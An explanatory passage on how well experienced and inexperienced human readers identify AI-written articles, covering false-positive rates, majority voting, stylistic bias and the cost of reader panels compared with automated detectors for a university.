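People with long experience of using AI models for writing and editing can identify AI-written text very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked five such people, none with special training, to judge 300 articles, half of them human-written. By majority vote, they missed one AI-written article and falsely accused no human writers.

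Individual readers were less reliable, with false-positive rates between 1.3% and 12%. Four other people, who rarely or never used AI for writing, were confident in their answers but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human articles they judged. A teacher's suspicion could therefore be much worse evidence than a good detector's score.

Voting helps because different readers make different mistakes. The five experienced readers had an average false-positive rate of 5.6%. If their errors were unrelated, at least three of them would wrongly flag the same article only about 0.2% of the time. A shared prejudice would remove this advantage, and these readers did rely on style. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, and they wrongly flagged some human articles that used words they associated with AI, such as "crucial". The inexperienced readers tended to attribute any neutral tone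 to a machine, which would make formal writers especially likely to be falsely accused.

The articles came from professional American publications, and all the readers were native English speakers, so the experiment can't show how these readers would judge a second-language writer. In Stowe's study of student essays, expert readers did little better than chance. The AI models also date from 2024. One of the five readers caught only 17% of articles by the most advanced model in the test, and none when the model had instructions to sound human.

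Cost is another obstacle. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10, while Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee at about two cents. Having a panel read all of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers would cost $750,000 a year. If a detector first selected 5% of them, the panel would cost $37,500, but the readers might trust the detector and look for reasons to agree with it. To avoid this, the university could mix flagged papers with unflagged ones and hide the scores until the readers had voted.
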